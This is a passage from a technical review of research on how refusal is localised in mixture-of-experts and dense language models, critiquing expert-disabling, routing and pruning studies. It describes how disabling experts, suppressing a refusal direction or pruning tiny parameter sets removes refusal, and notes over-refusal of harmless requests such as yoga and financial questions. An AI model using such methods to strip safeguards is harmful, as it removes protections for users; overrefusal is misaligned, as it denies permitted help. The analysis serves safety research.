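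*SAFEX* therefore tests each group separately. For the detection group, it averages an expert's output over the tokens of a request and trains a linear classifier to predict from this average whether the request is harmful. Classifiers trained on detection experts did better than classifiers trained on five random experts from nearby positions, on accuracy and the other measures it used. The outputs of detection experts therefore contain information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model may not use that information to refuse. A frequently used expert may also process more of each request than a random one, which would give its classifier more information.

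### Disabling the control group

For the control group, *SAFEX* prevents the router from selecting the listed experts and measures how often the model still refuses plain harmful requests. The table gives the results, with the shares of experts and the relative falls in refusal rate calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Experts disabled | Share of routed experts | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Fall in points | Relative fall |
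|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.20% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 | 23.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 | 0.35% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat | 5 | 0.29% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 | 24.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 | 0.78% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 | 27.7% |

*SAFEX* reports a 22% reduction for Qwen3-30B-A3B in the abstract of its NeurIPS 2025 version. The table shows that this means 22 percentage points.

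When Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 12 of its experts (0.2%), the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 6.4% to 28.4%. Anyone responsible for the model would consider that a serious failure. But the model still refused about three quarters as often as before, so most of its refusals didn't depend on those experts. *SAFEX* concludes that safety relies heavily on a small subset of experts, but its figures fit a weaker claim better, that a small subset contributes disproportionately.

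The June 2025 text of *SAFEX* compares its classifiers with random experts but doesn't report whether disabling 12 random experts would lower refusal as much as disabling the 12 it selected. The closest evidence it reports is for a different list of 15 experts, compiled without the stability step. Disabling those lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by only 7 points, to 86.6%. So disabling a dozen or so busy experts doesn't automatically lower refusal by 22 points, and the particular experts matter. However, this is one alternative list in one model, and the result depends a lot on how the list is compiled.

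*SAFEX* gives only refusal rates for this test, so the results also don't show whether the model answered the requests it stopped refusing or could no longer write properly. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found the second problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B after removing just three experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. The model's perplexity on encyclopedia text rose to 59.86, and its output became repetitive. These "super experts" produce extremely large outputs, and they were much the same for text in different languages, mathematics and code. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) used the same criterion and found the same three experts in both the original model and a later version that follows instructions.

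If a list of safety-critical experts happened to include one of these three, removing the experts on it could lower the refusal rate for reasons unrelated to safety. The model in *SAFEX* didn't collapse completely, since it still refused 71.6% of the requests, but partial damage could explain some of the fall. One way to check is to repeat the test but keep the super experts. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* did this after two versions of Qwen collapsed when it removed experts according to how often they were used. It reran those cases, removing the same number of other experts instead.

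### Harmful requests also differ in subject

Collections of harmful and harmless requests usually differ in subject as well as intent. Harmful requests are often about drugs, weapons, fraud or hacking, while harmless ones may be about recipes, job applications or holidays. Because of this difference, called the topic confound, an expert that specialises in chemistry will activate more often on the harmful set even if it plays no part in refusal.

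Suppose an expert processes 20% of the tokens in requests about chemistry and 5% of the tokens in all others, whatever the person's intentions. If 40% of the harmful requests but only 2% of the harmless ones are about chemistry, and the requests are equally long, its share is

$$0.40 \times 20\% + 0.60 \times 5\% = 11\%$$

on the harmful set and 5.3% on the harmless set. The expert is twice as busy on harmful requests, and a researcher who ranked experts by this difference would put it near the top of the list. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the error comes from how the sets differ and not from chance.

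Disabling the expert doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the model stopped refusing requests about nerve agents, the expert might have been producing the refusal, or it might have been helping the model represent what a nerve agent is. Refusal would depend on the expert in both cases, but only in the first would it be a refusal expert.

The confound is probably more serious in some models than in others. Jiang and colleagues found little specialisation by subject in Mixtral, and *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) takes this as a reason to study whether Mixtral's routing responds to intent. Models whose developers balanced the load over the whole training batch specialise more by subject, so a simple comparison of harmful and harmless requests is more likely to mislead.

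### Does the router respond to refusal or to the subject?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, tried to separate the two with three comparisons. Two measures recur in them. One is how many of the eight most heavily used experts in each layer two texts have in common, averaged over the layers. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how different two distributions P and Q are:

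$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P log(P/M) over all the experts. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the router sends half of one text's tokens to expert A and half to B, and half of another text's tokens to A and half to C, the JSD is 0.5.

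In the first comparison, Zhang and colleagues paired a harmful request with a prewritten refusal and recorded how the model routed the refusal's tokens. They did the same with a reply that complied. As a control, they compared the routing for refusals of different harmful requests.

| Model | JSD, refusing and complying | JSD, two refusals | Shared experts (of 8), refusing and complying | Shared experts (of 8), two refusals |
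|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.0434 | 0.2466 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0135 | 0.3491 | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.0054 | 0.0309 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

In all three models, the routing changed much less between refusing and complying with the same request than between refusals of two different requests. This is puzzling because two refusals often use the same words, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer do not. Nuriyev and Kulp could reconstruct most input tokens from the selected experts alone, so one would expect different words to produce quite different routing. Perhaps the earlier request influences the routing of the reply more than the reply's own words do, but the result needs replication with published examples of the replies.

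The second comparison used harmless requests about coding and translation. Zhang and colleagues added an opening that made the model reply in the style of a refusal. This changed the routing only slightly, with a JSD of 0.0098 for coding and 0.0346 for translation. The JSD between coding and translation requests that both had the opening was 0.3379, and they shared on average only 2.93 of the eight experts. The comparison is rather strongly biased towards finding an effect of subject, because the routing was measured on the request, not the reply. Most of the text was therefore the same with and without the opening, while the coding and translation requests were very different from each other.

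The third comparison controls for topic most directly. Zhang and colleagues wrote harmless counterparts to seven harmful requests, keeping the subject and sentence structure as close as they could. For example, they replaced a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity with one on getting a legal identity. The average JSD within these pairs was 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 between random harmful requests and 0.2282 between random harmless ones. Changing the intent therefore shifted routing a little over 40% as much as changing the whole request.

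That is less than the effect of subject, but it isn't negligible. Some of it may still come from subject, because some pairs are loosely matched. For example, a request about deceiving one's boss became one about getting a good job. Seven pairs is also a very small sample. *RARE* (2026) reports the same three figures to four decimal places, so it can't count as independent confirmation. It does conclude, with suitable care, that behaviour can change without the router choosing different experts, but that the comparisons do not rule out experts associated with a behaviour.

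The high averages do not rule out such experts. An overlap of 7.18 out of 8 means that refusing and complying differed by 0.82 experts per layer in Qwen3-30B, or about 39 experts over its 48 layers. The control group in *SAFEX* has only 12 experts, so all of them could be among those that changed.

Experts could also matter for refusal even if the router selects them only by subject. Suppose the router sends everything about explosives to the same eight experts. Safety training could change the parameters of those eight so that they produce a refusal for a request to build a bomb but not for a question about mining. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, and report that changing a small number of experts considerably weakened refusal in five models. If they are right, different subjects may have different refusal experts, and a single list of refusal experts for the whole model would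 partly reflect which subjects were most common among the test requests.

Refusal may be located in particular neurons rather than in whole experts. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues found in *GateBreaker* that refusal in eight sparse models depended heavily on a small share of the neurons inside certain experts.

### Is "routing" the same as "alignment"?

*路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), an unreviewed manuscript by Fang from March 2026, argues that refusal depends on how the router coordinates the experts and not on the parameters of individual experts. It bases this on comparing two experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Disabling selected experts had no effect, whereas choosing experts at random nearly eliminated refusal.

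Fang first compared how often each expert was active on harmful and harmless requests. The average JSD over the 48 layers was 0.194, and harmful requests used fewer experts. The entropy of their routing, which measures how evenly a layer's tokens are spread over its experts, was 5.67 bits, against 6.08 for harmless requests. This is equivalent to an even spread over about 51 experts instead of 68. Fang treats this as a sign of specialised safety processing, but harmful requests would also use fewer experts if they covered fewer subjects than the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs suggest that subject explains much of such differences.

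Fang then took the five experts with the largest difference in activity between the two sets and changed how the router used them.

| Routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B | Refusal rate on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Normal | 100% |
| Five experts excluded | 100% |
| Five experts always included | 95% |
| Random experts for every token in every layer, average of 22 runs | 8.4% |

The second row is the manuscript's evidence for its claim that no small group of experts is necessary for refusal, but it covers only one group of five, chosen by a method that the topic confound affects badly. *SAFEX* disabled 12 experts in the same model, chosen by comparing plain and disguised requests, and found that this affected refusal. Both results can be correct if the five experts mainly handled the subjects of the harmful requests.

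The experiment may also have used too few requests to detect a small effect. The manuscript describes a set of 50 harmful requests, but a refusal rate of exactly 95% isn't possible with 50, so this experiment probably used fewer, perhaps 20. If excluding the five experts had caused the model to answer one in ten harmful requests, there would still be a 12% chance that it answered none of the 20. A fall in the refusal rate as large as the one in *SAFEX* would almost certainly have been detected.

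The random routing experiment damages the model far more. In each of the 48 layers, a random set of eight experts includes an average of only 0.5 of the eight experts the router would have selected, and about 59% of the time it includes none. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports a related experiment on the instruction-following version of the same model. With only the router's top four experts active instead of eight, the average score on 11 benchmarks fell from 67.5 to 62.1. With only the top two, it fell to 22.7, and the score on school-level mathematics dropped from 94.4% to 22.9%. Random routing usually keeps even less of the router's choice and adds the output of seven or eight experts unrelated to the token, so the model probably wrote gibberish.

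Fang reports no check that the model's output stayed coherent. The judge was a keyword search with 38 phrases that indicate refusal and 8 that indicate compliance. The manuscript defines attack success as any response that isn't a refusal, so incoherent text counts as a successful attack. It lists the keyword judge among its limitations, but only because the judge might miss subtle cases of compliance.

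Even if the text had been coherent, the experiment couldn't show that refusal is in the router rather than in the experts. Fang argues that random routing activates the same experts as before, only in the wrong combinations. That is true of the model as a whole, but for any particular token, each expert now has only a 6.25% chance of being active. If refusal depended entirely on 12 experts, random routing would switch each of them off about 94% of the time, and refusal would collapse just as it would if it were in the router.

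The manuscript also introduces a "fragility score", the standard deviation of the refusal rate over the random runs divided by its mean:

$$F = \frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \frac{0.057}{0.084} \approx 0.68$$

It interprets any value of F above 0.5 as high sensitivity to changes in routing. But the formula omits the normal refusal rate, so F doesn't measure how far refusal fell. If random routing had produced a refusal rate of exactly 8.4% every time, F would be 0, although refusal would have collapsed just as badly. If the rate had averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 34 points, F would still be 0.68.

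The score may mostly reflect the small number of requests. If each of 20 requests had an independent 8.4% chance of a refusal, chance alone would give the refusal rate a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs, slightly more than the 5.7 points Fang observed. With 50 requests, the standard deviation would be 3.9 points.

A more gradual version of the experiment would be more useful. Researchers could replace one of the eight experts at random, then two, and so on, measuring refusal and performance on harmless tasks at each step. If refusal fell well before performance did, it would be unusually sensitive to routing. If they fell together, the loss of refusal would be part of the general damage that random routing does to the model.

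### Correlation, necessity and sufficiency

Counting active experts, measuring routing divergence and training classifiers on expert outputs can all show that experts correlate with harmful requests or refusals. Matched requests make the correlation more informative because they remove much of the difference in subject. None of these methods can show that the model would behave differently without the experts, and a very active expert can be nearly dispensable. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the most heavily weighted experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time while the model processed encyclopedia text. Removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 in five of the six layers tested, and by 0.431 in the last layer.

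Even in the last layer, removing seven experts barely affected most tokens. The median increase in loss was below 0.02, but for the worst-affected 5% of tokens the loss rose by more than 2.6. An average can therefore hide a large effect on a few tokens. For refusal, those could be the first few tokens of a reply, where the model starts to decline or answer, so it makes sense to measure the effect there separately.

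Disabling experts can test whether refusal depends on them, provided there is a good control. The usual control is to disable random experts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking one expert associated with time lowered the relevant probability by 33.7% on prompts about time, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. *MESA*, which proposes a way of spreading safety over more experts, compares disabling random experts with disabling the five or ten most safety-critical ones. But random experts are a weak control because the router would rarely have selected them anyway. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, twelve random experts account on average for less than one of the 384 expert activations per token. A fairer control would be to disable other experts that the router selects as often on harmful requests as the suspected ones.

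*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) adds a second control that would suit refusal well. The paper looks for experts that hold particular facts. Besides disabling random sets of the same size, it disables the experts identified for one question while asking a different one. To apply this control to refusal, researchers could identify experts from requests about fraud, disable them, and then test requests about weapons. If the model stopped refusing both, the experts would have a general role in refusal. If it stopped refusing only the fraud requests, they would probably specialize in fraud, or in refusing it.

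When disabling experts has no effect, other experts may have taken over. A model might do without any one group of five experts but not without a larger set that includes them, so a negative result is weak evidence about larger sets. Repairs work best on far more experts than the 12 in the *SAFEX* control group. Liang and colleagues got the best balance between safety and general ability by retraining about 10 to 15% of the experts in each layer, or roughly 100 to 160 experts in OLMoE. Retraining fewer improved safety less. Improving refusal may take more experts than weakening it, but the same difference would be expected if the 12 experts in *SAFEX* were only the most influential part of a larger group.

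Sufficiency is the hardest of the three to test, and there is little evidence for it. A group of experts would be sufficient if activating it made a model refuse something it would otherwise have answered. Fang forced five experts to be active, but on harmful requests that the model already refused every time, so the refusal rate couldn't rise. Repeating the experiment on harmless requests would test sufficiency, though only coherent refusals would count as evidence for it. A more demanding test would be to copy the suspected experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B into Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the version from before post-training, and see whether it began to refuse. If it didn't, the experts might still be essential to refusal but depend on changes that post-training made elsewhere in the network.

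## How much of refusal lies outside the experts, and is it any less concentrated in dense models?

Refusal in sparse models seems to depend on attention as well as on the experts, but the two work together so closely that neither may account for a fixed share of refusal. There is no good evidence that refusal is less concentrated in dense models. In two dense models, removing about one parameter in 100,000 stopped the model from refusing nearly all harmful requests. Evidence that a few experts matter for refusal therefore does not by itself show that sparse activation concentrates it.

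### A direction in the residual stream

Much of the research on this question treats refusal as a direction in the residual stream. A token's vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A model can represent a property, such as the language of a text, by how far the arrow extends in one direction. For a direction r of length 1 and a vector x, this extent is the dot product r · x, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. In two dimensions, if r is (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) extends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along r. The vector (4, −3) is just as long, but it extends 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 along r, so it has none of the property.

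*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 dense open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests they would normally have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. These results are evidence that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and research on individual experts mostly lacks such evidence.

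A single direction does not mean a single location. Because every part of the network adds its output to the residual stream, the total extent along r is a sum of contributions. Leaving out rescaling steps, for a sparse model it is

$$r \cdot x_{\text{final}} = r \cdot x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\ell} r \cdot \text{Attention}_\ell + \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i \in S_\ell} g_i \,(r \cdot E_i)$$

where ℓ runs over the layers and S_ℓ is the set of experts that the router selects in layer ℓ. If three attention layers contribute 2 each and ten experts contribute 0.4 each after weighting, the total is 10, of which attention supplies 60%. In a dense model, the last term is simply one contribution per feed-forward block.

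Even a complete list of these contributions would not show what refusal depends on, because each expert reads the residual stream before adding to it. An expert may contribute to refusal only because an earlier attention layer has marked the request as harmful.

### Comparing the experts with the whole layer

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, asked whether individual experts contain the refusal signal or it exists only in the output of a whole layer. For each of GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, they derived one refusal direction from the full residual stream after a layer, and others from the outputs of experts alone. They then suppressed each direction and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the model answered. If the experts contained the whole signal, suppressing the expert directions should have had about as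 large an effect as suppressing the layer direction.

The first comparison was within a single layer, the one where the layer-level signal had the strongest effect. There, the signal from one expert achieved on average 54% of the layer-level result, and the signals from all the experts together achieved 61%. When the expert signal could come from any layer, both figures rose to 78%. The layer with the strongest overall signal is therefore often not the one whose expert signals have the strongest effect.

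These percentages don't account for how often the model already answered harmful requests. With no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request), OLMoE answered 64 of the 100 requests, and it answered 90 when the layer-level signal was suppressed. An expert-level change with no effect would therefore still score 64/90, or 71%. Measured from each model's starting point, the published figures become 45% for one expert and 48% for all experts in the same layer, and 73% and 72% when the layer was free. This correction slightly widens the gap between the two comparisons.

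The averages also combine three very different models. The table gives the percentages of requests that each model refused, answered, or neither refused nor answered, across all the system prompts that Marbut and colleagues tried. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Signal suppressed | GPT-OSS-20B | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 20 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
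| Whole layer | 9 / 81 / 10 | 9 / 82 / 9 | 2 / 92 / 5 |
| All experts, same layer | 8 / 57 / 34 | 68 / 32 / 0 | 26 / 71 / 2 |
| One expert, same layer | 3 / 38 / 59 | 48 / 18 / 35 | 7 / 90 / 3 |
| All experts, any layer | 3 / 55 / 42 | 23 / 68 / 9 | 15 / 78 / 7 |
| One expert, any layer | 15 / 58 / 27 | 4 / 60 / 36 | 10 / 85 / 6 |

In GPT-OSS-20B, suppressing the signal from a single expert left even fewer refusals than suppressing the signal from the whole layer. It produced fewer harmful answers only because 59% of the replies were neither refusals nor answers, including garbled text and reasoning that the model would not normally show. For this model, the lower number of harmful answers is weak evidence of where refusal is located, since the expert-level change removed refusal and also disrupted the model's writing. The distinction between an answer and a failed answer is also the least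 certain part of the data, as it accounted for most disagreements between the human raters and the GPT-4o judge.

Mixtral gives the clearest evidence of a refusal signal outside the experts. It still refused 68% of requests when the signal from all the experts in the layer was suppressed, but only 9% when the whole layer's signal was suppressed. Much of the signal must therefore have reached that layer by a route other than its experts. In OLMoE, the signal from one expert was nearly as effective as the whole layer's, but OLMoE refuses only half of harmful requests, which makes it a poor model for studying refusal.

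Marbut and colleagues also tested whether the router's behaviour can identify the experts with the strongest refusal signal. They counted how often each expert ranked first on harmful and on harmless requests, then compared experts whose two counts differed widely with randomly chosen ones. The selected experts had a significantly stronger effect only in GPT-OSS-20B. In Mixtral with either of two safety prompts, the random experts had more effect on average. Marbut and colleagues suggest that their method may select experts that detect harmful content rather than ones that produce refusals. *SAFEX* draws the same distinction between its two groups of experts.

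The count may also exaggerate how specialised the experts are. GPT-OSS-20B uses four experts per token, and the first has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Ranking experts by how often they come first therefore leaves out three others per token that contribute almost as much.

### Does the rest come from attention?

Marbut and colleagues infer that attention plays a substantial part in refusal, for two reasons. One is the gap between the layer-level and expert-level results. But the residual stream after a layer also contains the output of every earlier layer, so after the twentieth layer it includes contributions from nineteen earlier sets of experts. The gap shows that refusal signal reaches a layer from outside that layer's experts, but not whether it came from attention or from experts in earlier layers. The better results when the layer was free to vary are consistent with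 earlier experts supplying part of the signal.

The other reason is the effect of system prompts. Marbut and colleagues tested each model without one, with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer set of safety guidelines. In the same-layer comparisons, the result for the experts was 76% of the layer-level result without a system prompt but only 46% with one, according to their text (the figures in their table average about 49%). They propose that the experts store the refusal learned in training, while attention applies the refusal specified by a system prompt.

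Attention must be involved in the second kind, because only attention can carry information from the system prompt to later tokens, but experts could still turn that information into a refusal. The fall is also smaller than it looks, because the models answered many more harmful requests without a system prompt, which inflates the 76%. Measured from each starting point, the experts' share falls from about 55% to about 42%.

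Marbut and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test would have to isolate attention's contribution, as they did for the experts. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports a related experiment on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Removing heads associated with refusal weakened it more than removing random heads did. This supports a causal role for attention, but estimating its share of refusal would require comparable interventions on attention and experts in the same model.

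Such a comparison would still be hard to interpret, because attention also influences which experts run. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which studied knowledge rather than refusal, found that suppressing a single attention head in a Qwen model lowered the router's average probability for its top four experts by 54%. If disabling a head reduced refusal, the head might have been producing the refusal or steering tokens towards experts that produce it.

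The share of refusal that lies outside the experts may have no single correct value. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) found that in a sparse model with 320 billion parameters, most of refusal depended jointly on the routed experts, attention and the feed-forward parts that process every token, and none of the three accounted for much of it alone.

A threshold can produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total along the refusal direction exceeds 4, and attention and the experts each contribute 5. Removing either one leaves 5, so the model still refuses and neither seems to matter, but removing both stops refusal. If each contributed only 3, removing either would leave 3 and stop refusal, so each would seem to account for all of it. Attention's share can therefore look like 0% or 100% even though the two contribute equally, depending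 on how far the total exceeds the threshold.

If a model keeps refusing after losing a group of experts, attention alone may supply enough of the refusal signal. Those experts could still matter for a disguised request, where the total signal is closer to the threshold.

### Dense models also depend on small sets of parameters

Researchers found small safety-critical regions in dense models before *SAFEX* looked for them in sparse ones. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 for parameters that mattered for safety but not for general ability. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. The smaller model's average accuracy on six language tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

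When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for safety without sparing those important for other tasks, refusal disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%. Disabling a whole expert carries the same risk because it removes everything the expert does, not only its part in refusal.

Wei and colleagues also found that more than half of the 1,024 attention heads in the smaller model could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads consistently separated safety from general ability less well than removing selected weights. Because so many heads carried information about harm, finding that information in a component is weak evidence that the component produces refusal. The same caution applies to classifiers trained on the outputs of experts.

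In the smaller model, the most important weights for safety and for general ability also overlapped less in the feed-forward layers than in attention. An MoE splits the feed-forward layers into experts, but the two functions were partly separate in those layers even in this dense model, which has no router.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found much smaller sets in newer dense models: the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They mainly studied the ability to write a harmful answer once refusal has failed, but they also examined refusal itself.

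To test refusal, they used the same settings as in their main experiments, removing at most about 0.001% of each model's parameters. The refusal rate fell from 85% to 6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 100% to 4% in Qwen2.5-14B. Both models answered trivia questions about as accurately as before, and their replies to harmful requests scored 0.73 and 0.78 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The drop in refusals therefore wasn't simply due to incoherent output, although coherence did decline somewhat.

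Refusal was also concentrated in a small share of the layers. In an experiment that used a larger set of refusal parameters, removing only those in five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as removing all of them. The three models have 32, 48 and 64 layers, so the parameters removed came from between 11% and 16% of each model's layers.

Harmful generation depended on a similarly small number of parameters but was spread over more layers. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of attack. In one of the hardest tests, with refusal also disabled, the harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.67 to 0.35. No quarter of that model's layers could account for the effect, and neither could any half of the layers in the two Qwen models.

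The parameters were largely shared across types of harm. When Orgad and colleagues identified them from requests about malware, removing them also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. They separated the categories carefully, leaving out requests that belonged to both the type used for the search and the type used for the test. (They report a similar concentration for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow harmful training.)

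Three controls make these results stronger than most of the evidence on experts. Removing random parameters matched to the original set in size, location and magnitude had essentially no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Removing the next-highest-scoring parameters was less effective. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, harmful generation declined roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

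General benchmarks still missed a substantial side effect. After losing its harmful-generation parameters, Llama-3.1-8B refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The Qwen models usually answered but often apologised first. Orgad and colleagues had noticed this caution in the models' replies and built a set of financial questions to measure it.

The degree of separation also depended on training and model size. With refusal disabled in successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, the best removal that lowered factual accuracy by at most 10 points reduced harmful answers by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after direct preference optimisation. In Qwen2.5, harmful generation was inseparable from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters and most separable at 14 billion and 32 billion. All of these models are dense, so a difference between a sparse and a dense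 model could come from their training or size rather than from the experts.

### Comparing equal shares of parameters

Disabling twelve experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which hold about 56 million parameters, or 0.18% of the model, lowered the refusal rate by 22 points. Orgad and colleagues lowered refusal much further in dense models by removing a share of parameters nearly 200 times smaller.

This doesn't prove that refusal is more concentrated in dense models, because the methods differ too much. Orgad and colleagues selected individual parameters by estimating how much each one affected the model's replies. *SAFEX* selected whole experts by how often they were active. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.001% of the parameters is about 305,000, or 6.5% of one expert. Disabling an expert therefore removes many parameters that probably have nothing to do with refusal, so its effect per parameter should be low.

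A fair test would take a dense and a sparse model with similar ability, size and safety training, and remove the same share of each by the same method. It should try several shares, such as 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, because one model might lose refusal suddenly and the other gradually, which a single comparison at 0.2% could miss.

"Equal share" also depends on which parameters are counted. The 12 experts make up 0.18% of all parameters in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but their 56 million parameters equal 1.7% of the 3.3 billion that the model uses for each token. If tokens were routed evenly, fewer than one of the 12 would be active per token on average, so they would account for only about 0.1% of the parameters in use. Total parameters are the natural basis for measuring how much of a downloaded model someone would have to change, while the parameters in use on harmful requests are more relevant to how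 much of the computation refusal needs.

Each removal should be compared with a random removal from the same model. For individual parameters, the random set should match the removed set in layer, component type and magnitude, as it did for Orgad and colleagues. For experts, the random set should also match in how often the router selects them on harmful requests.

The researchers would also need to check both general ability and over-refusal after every removal, since general benchmarks showed little sign that Llama-3.1-8B would refuse most questions about financial advice. They would also need a judge that separates refusals, harmful answers and failed replies, because the GPT-OSS-20B results show that this distinction can matter a lot.

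Finally, researchers should run the test at two levels of detail. In the fine version, they would select individual parameters anywhere in each model, including attention. In the coarse version, they would disable whole experts in the sparse model and equally large groups of feed-forward neurons in the dense one. A dense block has no built-in groups, so researchers could group neurons that tend to be active together and use random groups as a control.

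If the sparse model lost more refusal than the dense model in both versions, that would be good evidence that sparse activation concentrates refusal. If it lost more only in the coarse version, refusal would be no more concentrated than in the dense model, but the division into experts would make refusal easier to find and remove with simple tools.

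## Do dense and MoE models differ in how often they answer harmful requests?

Researchers have found no consistent difference. In several tests, an MoE model answered fewer harmful requests than a dense model with far fewer total parameters. Compared with dense models of about the same total size, MoE models ranged from clearly worse to clearly better. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of sparse activation, because the models in each pair also differ in size, training or both.

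### What a fair comparison holds constant

In an ideal experiment, a developer would train a dense model and an MoE model on the same text, give both the same safety training and send them the same harmful requests. The text matters because a model trained on more chemistry can give more useful harmful answers. Safety training probably matters more, since a developer can make either kind of model refuse more often by adding examples or a round of preference training.

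Models from the same family don't always have the same safety training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen team put the dense Qwen3-32B through all four stages of post-training, but trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B to imitate larger models. Qwen3-32B is the dense model closest to Qwen3-30B-A3B in total size, but the two learned to refuse through different training.

Size is harder to hold constant because an MoE model has two parameter counts, total and active, while a dense model has one. Compared with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters would do about the same computation but have a ninth of the total parameters. One with 30.5 billion would have the same total but do about nine times the computation, so a fair test needs both. If the MoE model refused less often than either dense model, that would be good evidence that sparsity weakens refusal,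 and if it refused more often than either, that would be good evidence that sparsity protects refusal. A result in between would mostly show that size matters.

The test conditions also have to match. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they reply, and users can turn this off, so the setting should be the same for both models. Numerical precision, the number of bits that store each parameter, could affect the two kinds of model differently. Rounding to 4 bits slightly changes every calculation in both, but in an MoE model it can also make the router choose a different expert when the experts' scores are close. Both models need the same judge too, but even that may not be enough, because a keyword judge that counts garbled text as a harmful answer will overstate the rate of harmful answers more for whichever model writes worse.

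Six works compare dense and MoE models on harmful requests. *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned* (Yan, Xu and He, 2025) used plain requests, while Fang and *SAFEX* also used disguised ones. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied how to make refusals more supportive, but repeated several tests on an MoE model. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) included one MoE model among several dense ones. *MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of much smaller models. The table lists the main model pairs and what they have in common.

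| Source | Dense model | MoE model | Total parameters, dense / MoE | Active parameters, dense / MoE | What roughly matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4B / 30.5B | 4B / 3.3B | Active parameters, family, reasoning mode |
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32B / 30.5B | 32B / 3.3B | Total parameters, family, reasoning mode |
| Yan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Mixtral 8x7B | 7B / 47B | 7B / 13B | Developer |
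| Yan and colleagues | Phi3-4B | Phi-3.5-MoE | 4B / 42B | 4B / 7B | Developer |
| Fang | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4B / 30.5B | 4B / 3.3B | Active parameters, family |
| *SAFEX* | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32B / 30.5B | 32B / 3.3B | Total parameters, family |
| Barmina and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 27B / 35B | 27B / 3B | Total parameters, family, test settings |
| Bach and colleagues | LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5, Dream-7B | LLaDA-MoE-7B | 7–8B / 7B | 7–8B / 1B | Total parameters |
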